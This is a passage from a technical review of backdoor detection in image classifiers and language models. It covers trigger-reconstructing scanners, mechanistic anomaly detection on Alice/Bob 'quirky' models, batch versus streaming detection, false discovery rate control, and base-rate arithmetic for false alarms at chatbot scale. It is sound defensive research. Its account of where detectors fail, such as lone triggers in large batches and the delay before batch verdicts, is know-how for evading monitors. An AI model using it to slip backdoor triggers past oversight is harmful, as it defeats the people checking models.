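It is also unclear whether a model should count as clean if it was attacked but has no working backdoor. One of Lelle's adapters had five poisoned examples in its training data but never learned to respond to the trigger. Lelle counts it as clean, and the prefix scanner passed it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, further training on clean data destroyed one model's backdoor, yet the scanner still ranked part of the old trigger first. Such an alarm correctly indicates tampering, but it is a false positive if the scanner is meant to detect only working backdoors. Bulut avoids the problem by excluding every update that didn't learn its intended behaviour, which makes the rates easier to interpret but removes borderline cases that users would encounter in practice.

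When a scanner reconstructs a trigger, the user can at least test it on new inputs. If the trigger has no effect, the alarm is false for the operator, though the trigger may still be a trace of a failed attack. If the trigger works, the model has a real weakness, and the user has to judge how serious it is. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made a chat model's answers more alike, which may be odd but harmless, whereas a patch that hides a stop sign is dangerous. If an experiment reported these cases separately, the buyer and the operator could each work out the FPR that matters to them.

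## What is gained by judging many inputs together?

Unlike a detector in the streaming setting, one in the batch setting can use patterns that appear only across many inputs, such as the group difference in STRIP's scores for a backdoor limited to certain classes. The most direct comparisons of the two settings come from research on mechanistic anomaly detection.

### Ordinary outputs with unusual causes

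The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The pictures look the same in both cases, but the model should produce them through different internal processing.

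The detector starts from a trusted set of inputs that the model is known to process normally, and flags an output if the model appears to have produced it in a different way. For instance, a backdoored classifier may label one image "aeroplane" because it shows wings and another because it contains a trigger.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues' detector tests whether trusted inputs can account for the model's output on a new one. It makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their original values. After each change, it records the loss on the new input and on every trusted input. The loss rises as the model becomes less sure of the label it originally predicted, so the detector doesn't need the correct label. It then correlates the new input's series of losses with each trusted input's series.

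Suppose four such changes give a trusted aeroplane image losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. A new clean aeroplane image has losses of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and a frog image with a trigger, also labelled "aeroplane", has losses of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The correlation with the trusted image's losses is 0.998 for the clean image and 0.08 for the triggered one. Changes that disturb the model's recognition of wings affect both real aeroplanes but not the frog.

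A backdoor must preserve predictions on clean inputs, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect those predictions. Keenan and colleagues tested this in a network with only about 12,500 weights. They needed 208 directions of weight change to account for 90% of the loss gradient on clean images, and 1,605 on triggered ones.

The simplest streaming score is the average correlation with all the trusted inputs. The best variant averages within each class and keeps the highest average, because a clean image should behave like the trusted images of at least one class. It also requires the losses to be similar in size, since weight changes tend to raise the loss more on triggered images.

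In the batch setting, the detector also correlates the test inputs with one another. It converts each correlation *r* into a distance, 1 − *r*, and uses UMAP, a standard mapping method, to place similar inputs close together on a map. It ignores distances between inputs with the same predicted label, since those inputs may behave alike merely because they share that label. An input's score is its average distance on the map from the ten nearest trusted inputs.

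### A rating at the best threshold

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. To compare detectors with methods that repair a model, Keenan and colleagues report the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy)/2,

where a negative fall counts as zero. Attack success is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label. A rejected triggered image counts as a failed attack, and a rejected clean image counts as a wrong answer.

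For example, if a trigger always works and the model is 90% accurate, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10% reduces attack success by 0.95 and accuracy by about 0.09. Its rating is therefore 0.93. A detector that never raises an alarm gets 0.5.

The table shows average ratings for models with 5% of their training images poisoned. STRIP had the highest overall average of the seven older defences.

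| Images | STRIP | Best streaming variant | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 settings | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The batch detector beat this streaming variant in 22 of the 25 settings. The three exceptions all involved WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image.

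These ratings don't show how well the detectors would work at a preset FPR, because each detector used the threshold that maximised its rating on the test images, and the FPR at that threshold can be high. Suppose that the trigger always works, the model is always right on clean images, and both groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread. A rating of 0.928 then means a TPR of 92.8% at an FPR of 7.2%, and the TPR would fall to 72% at an FPR of 1%. For the batch rating of 0.972, the same calculation gives a TPR of 93% at an FPR of 1%, so batches might help even more at a strict threshold than the ratings suggest. Real scores may behave differently. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for an FPR of 5% on trusted inputs, but the published ratings don't use a threshold set this way.

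With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the average rating was 0.70 for the batch detector, 0.63 for the best streaming variant and 0.59 for the best older defence. These low ratings may partly reflect weak attacks. If a trigger works on only 40% of images, even a perfect detector can't get a rating above 0.70.

The test batches were also unusually favourable to a batch detector, because almost half of their images were triggered (4,500 triggered and 5,000 clean for CIFAR-10). The 5% and 0.1% refer to the training data, not to these batches.

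### Quirky language models

The research group EleutherAI compared the two settings on language models that answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. In the original experiments by Mallen and Belrose (2023), the models answered correctly for Alice but used an unreliable rule for Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 is 36. One detector separated the Alice prompts from the Bob prompts with an AUROC of 94%.

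Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors were partly recognising the names, so they used 16 names of each kind. The trusted set contained easy questions with four Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. Detection became harder on most tasks.

The table gives AUROCs for two detectors that use the model's activations. The streaming detector, local outlier factor, checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do. The batch detector, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the unlabelled inputs vary more than the trusted ones.

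| Task | Mistral 7B, streaming | Mistral 7B, batch | Llama 3.1 8B, streaming | Llama 3.1 8B, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58* | 0.62* |
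| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57* | 0.39* |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

An asterisk marks a model that never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. The paper says it excludes these models, but the published averages include them. Without them, the Llama averages are 0.81 for streaming and 0.86 for batch.

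The batch detector helped most on sentiment, where its AUROC was about 0.3 higher on both models. Both detectors failed on city populations with Llama, although that model had learned the quirk. They also did poorly on the science questions. Over 99% of the easy trusted science questions had the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard test questions had the answer "false", so even normal test inputs looked unlike the trusted set. This shift in answers can't fully explain such failures, because the population questions had an equally extreme shift, yet detection on them was nearly perfect with Mistral.

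Choosing a better score sometimes helped more than judging inputs in a batch. For the sentence-implication task on Mistral, another streaming detector, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer, had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the batch detector.

It's also not entirely clear which inputs the batch detector learned from. Johnston and colleagues write that it learned from the unlabelled test inputs, whereas EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* (MAD is mechanistic anomaly detection) describes easy examples, both normal and quirky. If the update is right, the gain came from having seen quirky examples earlier, not from judging the test inputs together.

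Keenan and colleagues also tested their batch detector on a quirky arithmetic model and got an AUROC of 1.0. But they used only the names Alice and Bob, and the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

### Why triggered inputs give one another away

Inputs with the same trigger set off the same processing, so they tend to be unusual in the same way. Suppose a detector records 100 independent measurements of each input, each with a standard deviation of 1 on clean inputs. A trigger shifts them by a total of 4 in one direction. A streaming detector that doesn't know this direction can only measure the overall distance from the clean average. The random variation in the other 99 directions hides most of the shift, so at an FPR of 5% the detector catches about 29% of triggered inputs.

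If half the inputs in a large batch are triggered, the variance along the trigger's direction is 5 instead of 1, so the detector can find that direction. It can then measure the inputs along that direction alone and catch 99% of the triggered ones at the same FPR.

The advantage disappears if only one input in a batch of 1,000 is triggered, because there is no other triggered input for it to resemble. The variance along the trigger's direction is then 1.016, while a clean batch of that size has a variance of about 1.7 in some direction by chance alone. If the batch contains no triggered inputs, the detector may still raise false alarms about a group that stands out, such as questions on an unusual topic.

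Keenan and colleagues say shared processing likely explains their batch results. That explanation does not fit well with their procedure, which ignores distances between inputs with the same predicted label. In their image tests, successful triggers always produced the same label, so triggered images could cluster only indirectly, through their relations to other images.

### Removing a fixed share

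The simplest way to turn batch scores into verdicts is to flag a fixed share of the batch, such as the 5% with the most suspicious scores. This rule needs no calibration set, but the number of alarms doesn't depend on how many inputs are triggered. In a batch of 1,000, it always flags 50 inputs. If none is triggered, all 50 are false alarms, and if 200 are triggered, it misses at least 150. False alarms may be tolerable when cleaning training data, but not when checking live traffic.

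### Controlling the false discovery rate

A better rule adjusts the number of alarms to the evidence. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, first convert each score into a p-value using *n* clean calibration inputs:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high)/(*n* + 1).

Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 5% keeps the average FPR at or below 5%, by the rank argument for calibration sets. The false discovery rate (FDR) is instead the expected share of alarms that are false, with the share counted as zero in a batch without alarms.

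The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to a chosen level α. It sorts the *m* p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags every input up to that rank. Here is an example with ten inputs and an FDR limit of 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
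| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.330 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.520 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | No | No |

The procedure flags four inputs, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. If all ten inputs were clean, an average of 0.4 of them would have p-values of 0.04 or less, which is 10% of the four flagged.

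If the two lowest p-values were 0.45 and 0.62 instead, no p-value would be within its limit, so the procedure would flag nothing. The inputs with p-values of 0.034 and 0.038 would no longer be flagged, even though their own p-values hadn't changed, because there would no longer be two inputs with lower p-values.

If every input in a batch is clean, any alarm makes the share of false alarms 100%, so the procedure can raise an alarm in at most 10% of such batches. This is its main advantage over removing a fixed share of inputs.

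The limit applies to the average over many batches, so the share of false alarms in a particular batch can exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) points this out and derives bounds on the share in a particular batch that hold with high probability.

### Rare triggers in large batches

In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 and 2,500 calibration inputs. At an FDR limit of 10%, the procedure flagged a lone anomaly 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25, but only 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. When nine other anomalies replaced clean inputs in the larger batch, it flagged the original anomaly 69.9% of the time. That anomaly's score and p-value were the same in all three cases.

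A small calibration set can make detection almost impossible. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001. In a batch of 1,000 with an FDR limit of 10%, that is too high to pass at any rank below 10, so the procedure flags either at least 10 inputs or none. If the batch contains five triggered inputs, the defender finds only 3.1% of them on average even with a perfect score, and only when enough clean inputs also happen to have very low p-values. If it contains ten, the defender finds them all with a perfect score. To be sure of flagging a single triggered input with a perfect score, the defender would need 9,999 calibration inputs.

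With the more realistic AUROC of 0.99 and batches of 1,000 inputs, the procedure found 43% of the anomalies when there were twenty, 10% when there were ten, and 1.3% when there were five. A per-input threshold with a 1% FPR would catch about 83% in each case, but it would also flag about ten clean inputs per batch. Judging inputs together can therefore lower the TPR if the batch affects only the threshold, not the scores.

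A detector can learn a better score and still control the FDR, but only if it treats calibration and test inputs alike while learning the score. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) presents such a method. In its experiments, learning from a batch that contained anomalies substantially increased the number detected. Functional attribution scores an input by its distance from a set of trusted inputs, so it would need a second set of clean inputs for calibration, mixed in with the test inputs.

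### Batch after batch

Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately to each new batch doesn't keep the overall FDR within the limit. Suppose 99 batches are clean and one contains five triggered inputs, all of which the procedure flags. With a 10% limit, about ten of the clean batches will also produce an alarm, so about two-thirds of all alarms will be false.

Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) correct this in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* by adjusting the limit for each batch according to the limits and alarms in earlier ones. They tested the correction at a target FDR of 10% on credit-card transactions, about 0.17% of which were fraudulent. A comparable streaming procedure found 23% of the frauds, while the batch procedure found 24% in batches of 10, 30% in batches of 100 and 26% in batches of 1,000. These differences are small compared with the variation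 between random splits of the data, and the largest batches didn't find the most frauds. A larger batch provides more evidence but also sets a stricter limit for each rank.

### The cost of waiting

A live system must either hold its answers until the batch is complete or release them before it has a verdict. If a service receives one request a second, a batch of 1,000 takes almost 17 minutes to fill. That delay may be acceptable for documents processed overnight, but not for a chat or a face-recognition door lock. If the system answers immediately and checks later, the first triggered inputs will already have had their effect. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* compares backdoors to failures that must not happen even once in deployment, and a late alarm is little use against those.

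Computation adds to the delay. On one high-end graphics processor, functional attribution took 25 minutes for 12,000 images, or about 0.12 seconds each, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. For a language model with two billion parameters, it took more than three hours for 939 prompts, or 12 seconds each. Most of this time is spent running the model under hundreds or thousands of weight changes, so the streaming variant is slow too.

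Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector with a low alarm threshold on every input and passing only the suspicious ones to the slower method. An operator could also recheck past traffic in batches and use any cluster of triggered inputs to improve the streaming detector. This would help against an attacker who reuses a trigger, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once would never produce a cluster.

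## How many false alarms do these rates produce in use?

Even with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, nearly all of a detector's alarms may be false if prevalence is low. Prevalence is the share of inputs that are triggered or of models that are backdoored. Laboratory tests often set it at about half, but it is probably far lower in use.

### The share of alarms that are real

Let *q* be the prevalence, *T* the TPR and *F* the FPR. A fraction *qT* of all inputs are triggered and raise an alarm. A further fraction (1 − *q*)*F* are clean and raise one anyway. The share of alarms that are real, also known as precision, is therefore

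*qT* / (*qT* + (1 − *q*)*F*).

Suppose one input in 10,000 is triggered. A million inputs then include 100 triggered ones, and a detector with a TPR of 95% catches 95 of them.

| FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Raising the TPR hardly helps, because even a perfect TPR would add only five real alarms to each row. The FPR has to be about as low as the prevalence for half the alarms to be real.

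Model scanners may have a higher share of real alarms because backdoored models could be more common than triggered inputs. If 100 of 10,000 models have backdoors, a scanner with a TPR of 90% catches 90 of them. At an FPR of 5%, it also flags 495 clean models, so 15% of its alarms are real. At an FPR of 1%, it flags 99 clean models, and 48% of its alarms are real.

Both prevalences are illustrative. An operator can't count triggered inputs without a reliable way to recognise them, which is what the detector is meant to provide. One in 10,000 could be an average over many services, if one model in 100 has a backdoor and one in 100 inputs to a backdoored model contains its trigger. A service with a clean model has a prevalence of zero.

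The absence of an alarm is much more reliable than an alarm. At an FPR of 1%, the detector in the table passes about 990,000 inputs, of which five are triggered. An input that passes has about a one in 200,000 chance of being triggered, down from one in 10,000 before the check. The absence of an alarm is reliable mostly because triggered inputs are rare to begin with.

### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore prevalence when they interpret a test result, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this idea to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

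Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and a perfect TPR, two-thirds of alarms are real. If the TPR falls to 70%, the share is still 58%. But if the TPR stays perfect and the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%.

There were no experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate in intrusion detection, so Axelsson turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. By that standard, a backdoor detector would need an FPR below 0.01% at the prevalence in the table.

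Several of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times too high. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had FPRs of around 1 in 100, and only a few reached 1 in 1,000.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give a milder example, with one attack for every 100 harmless cases. A detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% has an ROC curve that looks excellent, yet it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them. When they surveyed researchers who had written such papers, 77% of those who replied agreed that the fallacy was common in the field.

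Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision because it reflects how common attacks are. They add that precision is misleading when attacks are overrepresented in the test set, as they usually are in tests of backdoor detectors. For example, TED-LaST's precision of 94% on equal numbers of clean and triggered images would fall to 0.16% if one image in 10,000 were triggered.

### Billions of messages

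Even a small FPR would produce many false alarms at the scale of ChatGPT, the largest chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted an average of 2,627 million messages a day on the consumer version in late June 2025. OpenAI's more recent data, in *Signals individual data* (2026), gives shares and rankings instead of totals.

The volume today is probably higher. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users also sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

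If a per-input detector checked 2,627 million clean messages a day, it would raise about 131 million false alarms at an FPR of 5% and 26 million at 1%. If each reviewer spent one minute per alarm and worked eight hours a day, the service would need about 55,000 reviewers at an FPR of 1% and about 550 at 0.01%.

If one message in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be 263,000 triggered messages a day, which seems far too many for a single service. If there were ten a day, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% would raise about 2.8 million false alarms for each triggered message it caught.

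Arp and colleagues suggest considering ROC curves only up to an FPR that is tractable in practice. That limit depends largely on traffic volume. A team that can review 1,000 alarms a day can handle an FPR of 1% if the service receives 100,000 messages a day. With ChatGPT's traffic in 2025, the same team would need an FPR below 1 in 2.6 million, far too low for the usual tests to measure.

Scanning models produces fewer alarms than checking inputs, but each one takes more work to investigate. Suppose a public hub holds a million models and 1% of them have backdoors. A scanner with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would flag 9,000 backdoored models and 49,500 clean ones. Someone would have to investigate all 58,500, since trusting the flags without checking would mean accusing tens of thousands of honest developers.

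### Repeated checks

False alarms also accumulate for each user. If errors are independent, the chance that a detector flags at least one of *n* clean inputs is

1 − (1 − *F*)^*n*.

| FPR | 26 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,352 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 23% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 13% |

In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 per user, or 1,352 a year. At an FPR of 1%, a user who sends 26 messages a week would have nearly a one-in-four chance of getting at least one false alarm in a given week. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 inputs at 5%, the FPR would have to be about 0.05%.

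Software that calls a model many times to complete one task faces the same problem. If a task takes 500 calls and any alarm stops it, an FPR of 0.1% would interrupt 39% of clean tasks.

Errors are rarely independent, because the same person tends to send similar inputs. Suppose a detector has an FPR of 10% for one user in ten (perhaps people who paste in long documents) and never flags the others. The average FPR is still 1%, but only 10% of users get a false alarm in 100 inputs, instead of 63%, and those users get about ten each. The service is almost unusable for them, which the average FPR doesn't show.

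False alarms also accumulate when scanning whole models. A company that scans a new version of its model every month with an FPR of 5% has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Running three different scanners on a single clean model, each with an FPR of 5%, gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Both figures assume that the errors are independent.

### Scanning first and checking inputs afterwards

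An operator can use both a model scanner and a per-input detector. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that no single safeguard is enough. They advise organisations to check where data and models come from, use filtering at run time, and monitor continuously.

Suppose a scanner misses 10% of backdoored models and a per-input detector misses 5% of triggered inputs. If the errors are independent and every backdoor is used equally often, only 0.5% of triggered inputs get past both. This is probably optimistic, because a backdoor that is hard to find in one way may be hard to find in another. If every triggered input the detector misses goes to a model the scanner also missed, 5% still get through, and the scanner stops no attacks that the detector would have missed.

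The scan makes the system as a whole safer, but it also makes later run-time alarms less likely to be real. If 1% of models have a backdoor and the scan has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor. If one input in 100 to a backdoored model is triggered, the average prevalence of triggered inputs falls from one in 10,000 before the scan to about one in 100,000 among models that pass. For a per-input detector with an FPR of 1%, the share of alarms that are real then falls from 0.9% to 0.1%.

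Model scans and run-time input checks can each provide evidence for the other. If a scanner reconstructs a trigger, the operator can search past inputs for it. An input detector with a true FPR of 1% should raise about 100 alarms in 10,000 clean inputs. If it raises 200, the operator has a reason to scan the model again, after checking whether ordinary inputs have changed.

### A cheap check followed by a costly one

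Keenan and colleagues suggest running a compute-heavy check only on inputs that a lighter check finds suspicious. This approach can also work for model scanners. The system raises an alarm only if both checks do.

Running times show why this is attractive. LoRAScan takes about 30 milliseconds per prompt, while functional attribution took about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with two billion parameters. If the cheap check passes on 3.4% of prompts, the average time is

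0.03 + 0.034 × 12 ≈ 0.44 seconds.

This is only a rough guide because it combines measurements from different models. The delay is also uneven, since anyone whose prompt looks suspicious waits the full 12 seconds rather than the average.

Screening with a faster method first can save even more time when scanning whole models. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast, and trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger, as more powerful but computationally intensive. A full Neural Cleanse scan of one ImageNet model took more than 55 hours. At that speed, scanning the imaginary hub of a million models would take about 6,300 years of computing, while scanning only the 58,500 models flagged by a faster method would take about 370 years. The faster method would have to work on the models being scanned.

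Suppose again that 100 of a million inputs are triggered. The first check, which takes less compute, has a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 5%, so it sends 98 triggered inputs and 49,995 clean ones to the second check. The second check, which takes more compute, catches 95% of those triggered inputs and has an FPR of 1% on ordinary clean inputs.

The combined TPR is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the combined FPR is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, or 500 false alarms per million clean inputs. That assumption may not hold, because the clean inputs that reach the second check aren't typical: the first check has already flagged them as suspicious.

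Suppose the low-compute check flags prompts with unlikely words. A chemist's question full of compound names will then go to the high-compute check, which will probably raise an alarm too if it is also sensitive to unlikely words. The table shows how much this affects false alarms.

| Costly check's FPR on clean inputs flagged by the cheap check | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
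| 1% | 500 | 16% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The last row is the worst case. If the slow check examined all 999,900 clean inputs, it would raise 9,999 false alarms, and in this row the fast check also flags every one of those 9,999 inputs. The fast check still saves computing time but prevents no false alarms.

The designer should therefore measure the FPR of the second, more compute-intensive check on clean inputs that the first check has flagged, and use those inputs to set its threshold. This requires many more clean inputs. Limiting the average FPR to 1% takes at least 99 calibration scores, and a first check with an FPR of 5% has to run on about 2,000 clean inputs to flag 99. If the designer changes the first check's threshold, different inputs will reach the second check, and the designer will have to measure its FPR again.

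The two checks should ideally rely on different evidence. Keenan and colleagues argue that functional attribution complements detectors based on a model's activations because it doesn't use activations. The two methods are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes, but both may still flag an unusual clean input.

A two-step system can't recover a trigger that the cheap check has missed, which is why the cheap check needs a lenient threshold.

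### Setting a threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *C* be the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed trigger. For an input with score *s*, an alarm prevents an expected loss of *P*(triggered | *s*) × *M* and causes an expected loss of *P*(clean | *s*) × *C*. The detector should raise an alarm whenever the loss it prevents is larger than the loss it causes.

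By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the input is triggered are the odds before seeing the score, *q*/(1 − *q*), times the likelihood ratio Λ(*s*). The rule is therefore to raise an alarm when

Λ(*s*) > (1 − *q*)*C* / (*qM*).

This is the Neyman-Pearson test again, but costs and prevalence now determine the cut-off instead of a preset FPR.

For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and equal spreads, the likelihood ratio is exp(*ds* − *d*²/2), where *d* = 2.33 is the distance between the two means. If *k* is the right-hand side of the inequality, the threshold is

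*d*/2 + ln(*k*)/*d*.

The table gives the results for a prevalence of one in 10,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.14 | 0.08% | 21% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 57% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 12% | 88% | 0.07% |

The best FPR varies by a factor of about 150. For this detector and prevalence, an FPR of 1% is best if a miss is about 670 times as bad as a false alarm, and 5% is best if it is about 3,300 times as bad. If only one input in a million were triggered, both ratios would be about 100 times higher.

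A detector with a poorly chosen FPR can be worse than no detector. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, and the operator sets the FPR at 1%. In a million inputs, the detector prevents 50 misses, which would do as much harm as 5,000 false alarms, but it causes about 10,000 false alarms.

The table also shows that a detector can be worth using even if nearly all its alarms are false, provided that false alarms do little harm. The calculation assumes that every alarm gets the same response, which is true of a program that refuses requests automatically. Axelsson's argument about operators losing faith applies when a person handles the alarms. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the real one too, and the detector's TPR then overstates what the system catches.

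### What an alarm costs

A refused request is usually the least harmful result of a false alarm because the user can try again, but repeated refusals may drive the user away. Refusals also do much more harm when people need the answer immediately.

Human review spares most users a wrongful refusal, but the operator pays for it on real alarms as well as false ones. If a review costs *R*, a missed trigger costs *M*, and reviewers recognise a share *r* of triggered inputs, review is worthwhile when the probability that an alarm is real exceeds *R*/(*rM*). For example, if a review costs $2, reviewers recognise 90% of triggered inputs, and a missed trigger costs $10,000, review is worthwhile when more than 0.02% of alarms are real. Even the detector with an FPR of 5% in the first table meets that threshold. If a missed trigger costs $100, the threshold rises to 2.2%, and of the four FPRs in that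 table, only those of 0.1% or lower meet it.

Operators can also wait for more evidence before investigating a user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of this kind, because responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker who sends two triggered inputs among ten, and the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. If the operator investigates every user with at least one alarm, 0.1% of those investigated are attackers. If the operator waits for two alarms, the share rises to about 2%. As with batches, however, the attacker's first triggered input has already taken effect by then.

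A scanner's false alarm may delay a release by days or cause a sound model to be discarded, which can do thousands of times as much harm as refusing a harmless request. But a missed backdoor can also affect every user of the model, and backdoored models may be more common than triggered inputs. If one model in 100 has a backdoor and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off for the likelihood ratio is about 1. The cut-off is the same for inputs if one in 10,000 contains a trigger and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the owner responds to an alarm with a slower scan instead of discarding the model, false alarms do less harm and the owner can use a lower cut-off.

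All these calculations require a prevalence, *q*, that the operator doesn't know. It is easier to work out how high *q* must be for the detector to prevent more harm than its false alarms cause. When triggers are rare, this threshold is about *FC*/(*TM*). With an FPR of 1%, a TPR of 95% and a miss that does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is about one in 95,000. The operator then only has to judge whether triggered inputs are more common than that, though even this judgement may be little more than a guess.
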